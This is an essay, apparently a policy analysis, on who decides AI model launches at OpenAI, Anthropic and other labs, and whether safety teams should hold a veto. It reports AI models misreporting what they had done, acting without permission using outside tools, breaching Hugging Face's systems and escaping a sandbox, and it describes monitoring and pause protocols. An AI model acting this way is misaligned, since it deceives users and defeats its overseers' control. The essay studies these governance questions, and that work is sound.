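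Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review the leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public mission as well as profit, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept control of it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to be satisfied with the change, obtained safety commitments. The committee stayed with the Foundation's board and could require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even when a model was within the company's own risk limits.

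OpenAI's managers cannot override the committee, so it nearly has a veto. But its members do not test models themselves and depend on what the leadership tells them, much as NASA's senior officials depended on Marshall before the Challenger launch. They can demand any report, but they have to know which one to ask for. The framework lets any employee raise concerns about a possible violation, but it has no specific procedure for a member of the Safety Advisory Group who simply thinks the chief executive has misjudged the risk and wants to tell the committee.

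OpenAI has since added reviews earlier in a model's life. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before people outside the company can use it. The company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. A review at every stage would give the group more chances to object, but the word "may" does not clearly commit OpenAI to consulting the group each time.

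### Who held back OpenAI's models in 2026?

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped or slowed much of its work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tried smaller ones.

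The company also gave some staff a duty to pause a model's activity after a serious security alert. Automated monitors now watch models that use tools during training and testing, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a possible problem. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A dangerous run might therefore continue for about an hour. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

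This resembles the range safety officer's job more than the Safety Advisory Group's. The teams apply a rule that the company agreed in advance, and they do not have to prove that the danger is real or weigh it against the value of the work. If they are unsure, they stop the run. An unnecessary pause does fairly little harm, because they can restart the run. OpenAI introduced the rule for its own training, testing and internal use, so it gives these teams no say over a launch.

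The August changes also included the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the framework, which dated largely from 2023. On 7 August the company had concluded that Astra, its next major model, might have Critical abilities in cyberattack. The existing framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

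OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and sets out stronger safeguards for its release. So OpenAI worked out what a Critical model needed while it was preparing to launch one. This is not necessarily a fault, since nobody could have designed the safeguards in detail before seeing what such a model could do. But Thiokol and NASA also argued about a new limit on the eve of a launch, and the people who wanted the launch had a say in what it should be.

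Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated was responsible for deciding whether to clear Astra. The Safety Advisory Group was to judge the safeguards and make a recommendation, and the board committee could have stopped the release.

OpenAI can limit a launch to selected users. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Only a small group of vetted customers could use it at first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to approved security researchers over the following weeks. The framework allows the Safety Advisory Group to propose such limits. An adviser who can suggest a narrower launch may have more influence than one who can only say yes or no, because the leadership can accept the advice without giving up the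 product.

In late September OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns that researchers had raised during internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

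The researchers' findings clearly mattered, but this does not show that the researchers had the power to stop the launch. Jain explained the results, and Altman described the decision as a normal part of business, saying that the model would not have been good for users. The published accounts do not make clear who made the decision or whether the board committee was involved.

It was also a comparatively easy case for advisers. A model that misleads its users and exceeds its instructions is both more dangerous and a worse product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and hoped to use the same underlying model for later versions, so it lost little by waiting. A better test would be a model that customers loved and only the safety staff wanted to hold back.

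### Anthropic's two approvals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, centers on a document called a Risk Report. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks other staff, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or launch that depends on it should go ahead.

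The officer's duties also include approving decisions to develop or launch a model on the basis of the company's risk assessments. If the officer withholds approval, the launch should stop. No member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this sign-off power.

The officer's power in practice depends on how disagreements with the chief executive are resolved and on who can appoint or remove the officer, none of which the policy specifies. If the chief executive can replace the officer at will, he can probably get his way in the end, but he would have to explain the dismissal to the board and the staff. The officer also interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and proposes changes to it with the chief executive. Someone so involved in running the system may find it hard to admit that it has failed, as Morse and Kimball warned of researchers who became executives.

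After the chief executive and the officer approve a report, they must promptly send it, with the internal comments and their decision, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. Neither body normally has to approve a report.

The exception is that the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report when what Anthropic calls "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This analysis considers how much risk a launch would add to the risk that competitors' models already create. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic thinks a new model carries a 1 per cent risk of contributing to a catastrophe. That might be unacceptable on its own, but if other companies' models already create nearly the same risk, Anthropic might argue that its launch would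 add only a tenth of a percentage point.

A second approval is sensible here, because almost any company in a race can tell itself that its rivals would do the same anyway. But somebody has to judge whether the comparison played a "major" role, and the policy does not specify who. The chief executive and the officer see the report first. If they conclude that the risk is acceptable in its own right and mention competitors only in passing, the board and the Trust have no vote.

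Risk Reports are also not timed to launches. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and each describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model launched the day after that date might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months. The company must publish a separate analysis sooner if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, this analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Staff may therefore have been using such a model for weeks before anyone outside can read about its dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does include a section on the review of models before internal deployment.

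Outside review is limited as well. Anthropic must obtain it only when a report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time, and it approves the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the officer have usually decided. Anthropic has said it will try to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

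The policy is stronger on candour. At least 200 employees see the full report, so many people could notice if it misrepresented the evidence. Staff can report a possible breach anonymously to a choice of recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A complaint about the officer can go to a board member, and the board receives a quarterly summary of all complaints. At Bomber Command, by contrast, a junior scientist who thought Dickins was hiding something from Harris had no one else to report it to.

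These routes, however, are for reporting breaches of the policy, not ordinary differences of judgement. An expert who thought a risk was 5 per cent when the published report put it at 1 per cent would not be reporting a breach. The expert's best chance of being heard would be through the internal comments, which the chief executive and the officer must pass on to the board and the Trust.

### When Anthropic has promised to wait

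Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or launching models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3 of the policy replaced this with narrower promises. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay development and launch until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the leading competitors can make such an argument for their own models, Anthropic will delay until its precautions match theirs.

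Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained, among other things, that the company had abandoned unilateral commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, was more sympathetic. It argued that honesty about constraints was better than retaining commitments the company would not follow, but noted that the new reports still relied largely on what Anthropic chose to disclose about itself.

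The change also means that an officer who could once point to a rule requiring the company to stop now has to persuade the chief executive that stopping is wise. A written rule doesn't guarantee a stop, since Mulloy could waive the O-ring constraint without telling his superiors, but someone at least has to waive it before the launch can go ahead.

Anthropic can still choose to wait when the policy doesn't require it to, and it did so in November. In an essay published on November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next major model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay, which would give the company time to meet a higher standard. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco,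 2026) described the same essay as announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Training and release are different stages, and it is unclear from the two reports whether Anthropic had paused one or both.

Six weeks is a substantial delay because, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The chief executive announced the delay, which fits a system where he shares the final decision, but he did not say in the announcement who first proposed it or whether anyone opposed it.

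The main differences between the two companies' published rules are as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who analyses the risk | Testing staff, with outside experts in some cases | Internal experts |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | No separate body; the experts' draft and colleagues' comments go straight to those who decide |
| Who approves | Chief executive or his designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust when a comparison with competitors plays a major role |
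| Who can stop a launch | Chief executive, Safety and Security Committee, full board | Chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer; the board or the Trust when their approval is necessary |
| Who learns of the decision | Safety and Security Committee; employees who ask for a summary; the public, in less detail | Board, Trust and at least 200 employees in full; other staff and the public with redactions |

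### Google DeepMind and Meta

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that the policies generally provide for both internal and external oversight, but that each handles risk in its own way.

The February 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives the decision to committees. When a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, its developers write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body finds the argument adequate. These bodies could include the laboratory's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Such a committee has sign-off, and those who want to launch bear the burden of proof, as drug makers do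 under American law, but the committee's independence depends on who sits on it.

Meta's framework from the same month was closer to OpenAI's. Reviewers examined the remaining risk, and a leadership team then approved the model, asked for more tests or required more safeguards.

### What the law requires

Safety laws in California and the European Union require companies to have a process for deciding, but let them choose who decides. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both. It covers some harms much smaller than those in the Preparedness Framework, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Under the framework, OpenAI does not launch a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level. The company must also record why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's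 recommendations.

OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable, so the written justification probably matters more than the prohibition. If a launch led to a disaster, investigators could find out what the company had believed and what its advisers had recommended.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework of this sort. They must describe how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to launch a model or use it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance ensures that they do so. A company that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger. It does not require a company's safety staff or a state official to approve a launch.

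The law could make a company's own decision rule binding. If a developer's legal framework required a safety officer's approval, a chief executive who launched without it would risk a fine. But companies can keep such rules out of the legal document. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as separate from the framework it wrote for regulators, and Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents. Calvin complained that Anthropic's legal framework was weaker than its scaling policy and had no binding provisions on internal deployment. California may therefore be unable to enforce Anthropic's public promise to require the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval.

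The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They must assign clear responsibility for managing those risks at every level of the company and give enough resources to the people responsible. They must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally before they put it on the European market, but they do not have to wait for the office to agree.

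Under the AI Act, the European Commission can override a company's decision to launch a model. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it from the market. But a model can go on sale without the Commission's approval, whereas a new drug in the United States needs the regulator's approval first. Withdrawal may also come too late to prevent some harms. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that users have already downloaded.

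Government testers have even less power. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine some models before launch, by agreement with the companies. They can tell a company their findings, and a company that ignored a serious warning would put its reputation at considerable risk, but neither body can forbid a launch. They are in much the same position as the wartime scientists, except that they don't work for the people they advise.

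In his November essay, Amodei proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations. Under his proposal, regulators could block a commercial release, and also training or internal deployment, if they judged the risk unacceptable. He also wanted independent evaluators to work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Calvin had earlier criticised a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, saying it would make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model and would override parts of state law. A regulator's ability to stop a launch would depend on how much evidence the law required it to produce first.

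## Should AI safety teams hold a veto over launches?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes close to holding a veto over launches, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has none. Much of the public argument in 2026 was about whether to give a government a veto, but most of the reasons on both sides also apply to a veto held by a company's own staff.

### The case for a veto

Supporters of a veto start with the commercial pressure on the people who now decide on launches. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some former employees say competition with OpenAI has strained the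 company's commitment to putting safety before speed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned that month and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, argues that people with vast amounts of money or power at stake should not make such decisions alone, and that at least some of those involved should have no conflict of interest.

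There is plenty of evidence of this pressure but little of how often it changes a decision, because outsiders rarely learn which launches a safety team opposed. Amodei can point to times when he resisted it. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic, Amodei replied with a list of decisions that included delaying the model Mythos, and thezvi agreed that they had cost the company a lot. But Amodei chose that delay himself, and a veto would matter when the chief executive did not want to wait.

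A veto would not remove the pressure either. Anthropic holds that outside evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate. AI companies commonly pay employees partly in shares, so most safety staff would fail this test, though they probably have less at stake than the chief executive.

The second reason is that the public bears much of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a launch would earn a company $2 billion but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The company is worth $100 billion and can lose no more than that. Its expected loss is $1 billion, so the launch looks profitable to the company, but the total expected loss is $5 billion.

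But the public also gets many of the benefits. If the model were worth another $6 billion to its users, launching it would be right even after counting all the damage. A safety officer has no special ability to weigh these gains and losses for everybody, and nobody outside the company chose the officer to do it.

The harm to the public is therefore a better argument for a public authority than for an employee's veto. In June 2026 Amodei proposed a similar arrangement in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he no longer thought transparency laws were enough. He wanted qualified third parties to test models for dangers in four areas, including biological weapons and loss of control, and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw a model. His example was the Federal Aviation Administration, which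 inspects aircraft designs before they enter service.

A company's own veto avoids one legal difficulty with this plan. Encode, an AI policy group, quotes a warning from the policy analyst Adam Thierer that government control over releases could conflict with the American constitutional rule against censoring speech before publication.

The third reason is that some harms are permanent. A company that blocks a harmless model can release it next month, but nobody can recall a pathogen that a model helped someone make. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that OpenAI treated decisions to proceed the same way as decisions to halt. It recommended that each of the four groups involved in a decision be able to veto it.

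Waiting can do lasting harm too, if a careless competitor takes the lead. One of Calvin's complaints about Anthropic was that it said "you can't do safety from second place" after AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argued that the answer to dangerous hacking abilities was much better cybersecurity, not suppressing the abilities indefinitely. But these are objections to long pauses, and they carry little weight against holding a model back for a few weeks while someone checks it.

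### The case for advice

People who prefer advice to a veto expect others to share more with advisers who cannot block their plans. The Center for Data Innovation thinks voluntary testing gives the American government access to advanced models while keeping its relationship with the industry collaborative. According to Encode, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, suggested that consulting regulators before a release might be better than giving them a veto. Hill (2025) warned the US Senate's banking committee that banks might be less forthcoming with supervisors who seemed politically polarised. These are all predictions about governments, and Hill was worried about supervisors' bias rather than their power.

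Bank supervision provides some data, because examiners can see a bank's private records and make it change what it does. Beyhagdi, Chae and colleagues (2026) predicted the rating examiners would give each bank from information available to outsiders, then compared the prediction with the actual rating. The two differed more when examiners worked on site, when they were based near the bank, and when the bank was privately held, as one would expect if examiners were learning things that outsiders could not see. A rating one grade tougher than predicted reduced a bank's assets by 5.9 per cent and raised its capital ratio, a measure of its cushion against losses, by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points.

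Some of these differences could reflect inconsistent examiners. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts*, studied ratings of American banks and warned that human discretion can add costly noise. But Beyhagdi and colleagues found that the effects remained after they allowed for consistently strict examiners, so private information probably explains part of them.

The bank study is good evidence that people with power can still learn a great deal. It doesn't show whether they would have learned more without that power, because it included no examiners who lacked it. Banks must also legally open their books, whereas a product team may not mention an awkward result. But an AI safety team can test the model itself, so it depends less on the product team's account than Bomber Command's scientists depended on crews and intelligence officers. A company could also give the safety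 team automatic access to test results and training records.

Another argument for giving safety teams only an advisory role is that a veto exposes its holder to pressure. Morton Thiokol's managers reversed the company's objection to launching Challenger in about half an hour, after NASA, their customer, had attacked it. A chief executive also has more reason to appoint an agreeable head of safety if that person can stop a launch. An expert who is willing to disagree but can only advise may prevent more harm than an agreeable one who has a veto and never uses it.

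Advisers face pressure too, however. In early 2026 METR, which tests AI models, ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had no power over these companies, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledged that the need for good relations with them had affected its process, its disputes over redactions and some of its unflattering claims. A fixed term, with dismissal only by the board, would help protect an in-house adviser as well as a veto-holder.

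The last argument is that people no longer feel responsible when someone else can stop them. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, is an example. PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025) cites the Federal Reserve's review, which found that supervisors had put over 20,000 hours into the bank during 2022 without stepping up their response as its problems grew. The bank's board papers concentrated on meeting supervisory standards and answering supervisors' findings "rather than managing the actual risks of the firm". PwC wants to change how examinations work, so it had a reason to choose this example, but the example fits the argument well.

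Freeman Dyson described much the same feeling at Bomber Command, where no scientist had a veto. Dividing up the work may be enough to make people feel less responsible, whether or not one of them can stop it. This is probably the argument with the least evidence, since there is only one failed bank on one side and Dyson's memories on the other.

### How far the wartime example applies

Coastal Command's scientists and its commander both wanted to sink U-boats. They had many attacks to learn from, and crews could go back to the old depth-charge setting if the new one failed. These conditions made advice more persuasive and limited the harm that bad advice could do.

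Safety staff and executives at an AI company all want a model that does not mislead its users, but they may well disagree about launching a popular product that has a small chance of causing a disaster for people outside the company. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. A chief executive who put it at 1 per cent could accept all of Hubinger's test results and still disagree with him about a launch.

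Launches are also much rarer than attacks on U-boats. If a company had launched 20 equally dangerous models without a catastrophe, it still could not rule out a risk of up to 14 per cent per launch at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. But the next model is usually more capable than the earlier ones, so the record is even weaker evidence of its safety.

For common problems, though, the company has far more data than Williams did. Users send a popular model millions of requests, and staff can count how often it gives harmful answers or monitoring fails to catch misuse. An executive who doubts those counts can have someone repeat them. But a warning about a catastrophe that has never happened has to rest on laboratory tests and argument, as Boisjoly's warning about the O-rings mostly did.

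A launch is partly reversible. A company can start with a few customers and withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. Some dangers also arise before launch. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a veto over launches would not have prevented the break-in. To prevent such incidents, a veto would also have to cover testing and internal deployment, which would involve its holder in running the company almost every day.

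The wartime record is therefore a reasonable guide to frequent problems that staff can measure and fix, but a poor guide to the rare catastrophes that are the main reason people want a veto.

### A break-even calculation

The choice depends partly on how much information a veto would cost and how often leaders ignore advice. Let d be the probability that advisers detect a danger, and h the probability that leaders heed the warning. Then:

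chance that advice stops a dangerous launch = d × h

Suppose, for illustration, that a safety team detects 80 per cent of dangerous launches (d = 0.8) and its advice is heeded in 70 per cent of those cases (h = 0.7). Advice then stops 56 per cent of dangerous launches. A team that vetoed every danger it found would stop more only if it detected more than 56 per cent. Even if product teams became secretive enough to reduce detection to 57 per cent, the veto would still stop slightly more dangerous launches than advice.

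The result depends heavily on how often leaders heed warnings. If they heeded 95 per cent, advice would stop 76 per cent of dangerous launches, and even a small loss of candour could make the veto worse. If they heeded only 30 per cent, a veto would need to stop just 24 per cent of dangerous launches to match advice. A veto-holder who yielded to pressure one time in four would have to detect about 75 per cent of dangers to match advice that stops 56 per cent, which leaves little room for lost candour.

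A veto-holder will also block some harmless launches. Suppose that detection under a veto is 70 per cent, and that both the adviser and the veto-holder raise a false alarm about 10 per cent of harmless models. Leaders heed 70 per cent of the adviser's warnings, true or false. If one launch in 50 is dangerous, then in 1,000 launches:

| | Advice | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous launches stopped, out of 20 | 11.2 | 14 |
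| Harmless launches blocked, out of 980 | 68.6 | 98 |

The veto stops an additional 2.8 dangerous launches and 29.4 harmless ones. It is worth having if a dangerous launch does more than 10.5 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

The required ratio rises quickly if danger is rarer or the veto-holder is more cautious. The veto-holder is likely to be cautious, because people will blame them for a disaster but may never notice the lost benefits of a blocked model.

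| Share of launches that are dangerous | Harmless launches blocked under a veto | How many times worse a dangerous launch must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 10 per cent | about 11 |
| 1 in 50 | 30 per cent | about 80 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 per cent | about 210 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 per cent | about 1,600 |

If blocking a harmless launch costs $1 billion and a dangerous launch does $500 billion of damage, the ratio is 500. The veto is then worthwhile in the first three cases but not the fourth. It would almost never be worthwhile for minor harms, such as a model that sometimes gives rude answers. This suggests limiting any veto to a short list of catastrophic dangers.

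The example assumes that leaders reject true and false warnings equally often. If they can sometimes tell the two apart, advice works better than in the example. But leaders may also listen least when the launch matters most to the company. An average h of 0.7 could include 0.9 for minor products and 0.2 for a new flagship.

Outsiders don't know d or h for any company. A company could estimate d by planting known flaws in test models and counting how many its safety team found. It could estimate h by counting how often its leaders overruled the team, which is Aghion and Tirole's measure.

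### Between advice and a veto

Several arrangements would give safety staff more influence than an adviser has, but less than a full veto. These arrangements would probably have different effects on how well staff detect problems and how often decision-makers heed their warnings.

| Arrangement | Detection | Heeding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to delay | Better, because there is more time to test | Guaranteed for a while | Leaders can wait until the delay ends |
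| Joint approval | Teams have to produce evidence, but may choose it selectively | High, if the officer is hard to dismiss | The officer becomes a target |
| Appeal to the board | Little change | Better | Advisers may be afraid to use it |
| Published dissent | May suffer, as people write more cautiously | Better, if the company cares about its reputation | Executives may press advisers to agree |
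| Thresholds fixed in advance | Better, because staff know what to look for | Good when the result is clear | The company can dispute or change the threshold |
| Outside evaluators | Better, if they have enough access and staff | Somewhat better, through publicity | They depend on the company for access |

A *power to delay* deals well with harms that nobody can undo. The head of safety could hold back a launch for 30 days by stating a specific concern, and the chief executive would then decide. Product teams would have less to fear from a delay than from a veto, so they would have less reason to hide things. The company could limit the number of delays each year to discourage routine use. OpenAI has explicitly denied its Safety Advisory Group the power to delay launches.

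Under *joint approval*, the chief executive and a safety officer must both approve a launch, as at Anthropic. The officer's refusal blocks a launch just as a veto would, so the same worries about pressure and appointments apply. But a launch also cannot go ahead if the officer says nothing, so product teams have more reason to bring evidence of safety.

An *appeal to the board* leaves the first decision with the chief executive. In the earlier example, leaders ignored 30 per cent of warnings. If advisers appealed in half of those cases and the board agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, the share of warnings that had an effect would rise from 70 to 79 per cent. Advice with appeal would then stop 63 per cent of dangerous launches instead of 56, and a veto would have to beat that higher figure. This improvement depends on a board that knows enough to judge and is willing to act. *On OpenAI’s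 Preparedness Framework* questions how the board would stay informed and whether its members would feel able to use their power to overrule.

*Published dissent* would make it harder for a company to reject advice quietly. NASA published the objections of its two officials before Discovery flew in 2006, but AI companies usually decide for themselves what to reveal. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A company could instead publish one line stating whether its head of safety had supported the launch, which would be much harder to soften than a long report. But if a "no" could lower the share price, executives would have a strong reason to press for a "yes".

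### Thresholds and who sets them

A company can agree in advance to stop a launch if a test result crosses a set threshold, much like the limits a range safety officer applies. This can work well for something measurable, such as the share of attempts in which a user gets past a model's refusals.

A veto is harder to apply when people disagree about the measurement. Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November 2026 that the company seemed to have crossed it already. She based this on her reading of the policy and of a METR report on Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

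Companies can change thresholds too. All 12 company policies that METR compared have provisions for updating them. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that companies should adopt rough commitments early and improve them as they learn more, because rigorous ones might take decades to develop. This is sensible for a young field, but a commitment that a company can revise at any time does little to restrain it when a launch is especially valuable. A delay of several months before any weaker threshold took effect would help, because the company could not relax a rule for the model it was about to launch.

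A more basic objection is that a company sets the standard for its own review, so it can follow the review perfectly and still learn little about whether a model is safe enough. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company built new monitoring and replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. It judged everything the monitoring missed to be of low severity, and restored limited access. These were reasonable steps, but OpenAI had not published beforehand how well the monitoring had to perform. Its rule for models with Critical abilities also lets the company decide which safeguards are good enough for development to resume.

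A veto would solve this problem only if its holder were free to judge that the company's rules were too weak, and not just to check that staff had followed them. Otherwise someone outside the company should set or approve the standard, and the company should publish, before it has the test results, what would make it stop and what would let it resume.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that every company building the most advanced models give independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's. This was the first of three steps. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. In the third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

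The evaluators would verify that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company was doing what it claimed. Infobae reports that they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could talk directly to staff. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

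A month later Anthropic began giving a team from METR this kind of access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators knew about its systems and what it knew itself. CNA reports that six METR employees received office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits.

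METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish.

An earlier METR investigation, separate from the new arrangement, gives some idea of what such access can achieve. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. In a public report that August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of that report. Its central estimate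 was just below two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Someone with only the public report would not have known how close the figure was to two.

But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in that investigation, so readers could not check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions, but that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He argued that explaining exactly what had caused the acceleration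 could help other developers speed up too. This is a legitimate reason to redact, but it also applies to some of the facts that outsiders would most need to judge the danger. A government agency or a second evaluator could read the full version in confidence.

Six people can also examine only a small part of what a large company does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that big banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of experience. He wanted the number of evaluators to grow with the models' abilities. Companies also choose their own evaluators, so a company that disliked critical reports could look for a more lenient reviewer next time. A regulator or an independent fund could choose and pay the evaluators instead.

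In the earlier example, embedded evaluators might raise the chance of detecting a dangerous launch from 0.8 to 0.9 by noticing what the company's own staff had missed. If the prospect of a critical public report also raised the chance of the company heeding a warning from 0.7 to 0.8, advice would stop 72 per cent of dangerous launches, and a veto-holder would have to detect more than 72 per cent to do better. These gains are guesses, and the second depends on evaluators publishing before a launch or soon after it. Evaluators also have no power to hold a model back, so Anthropic could still release its next model even if METR publicly concluded that it was too dangerous.
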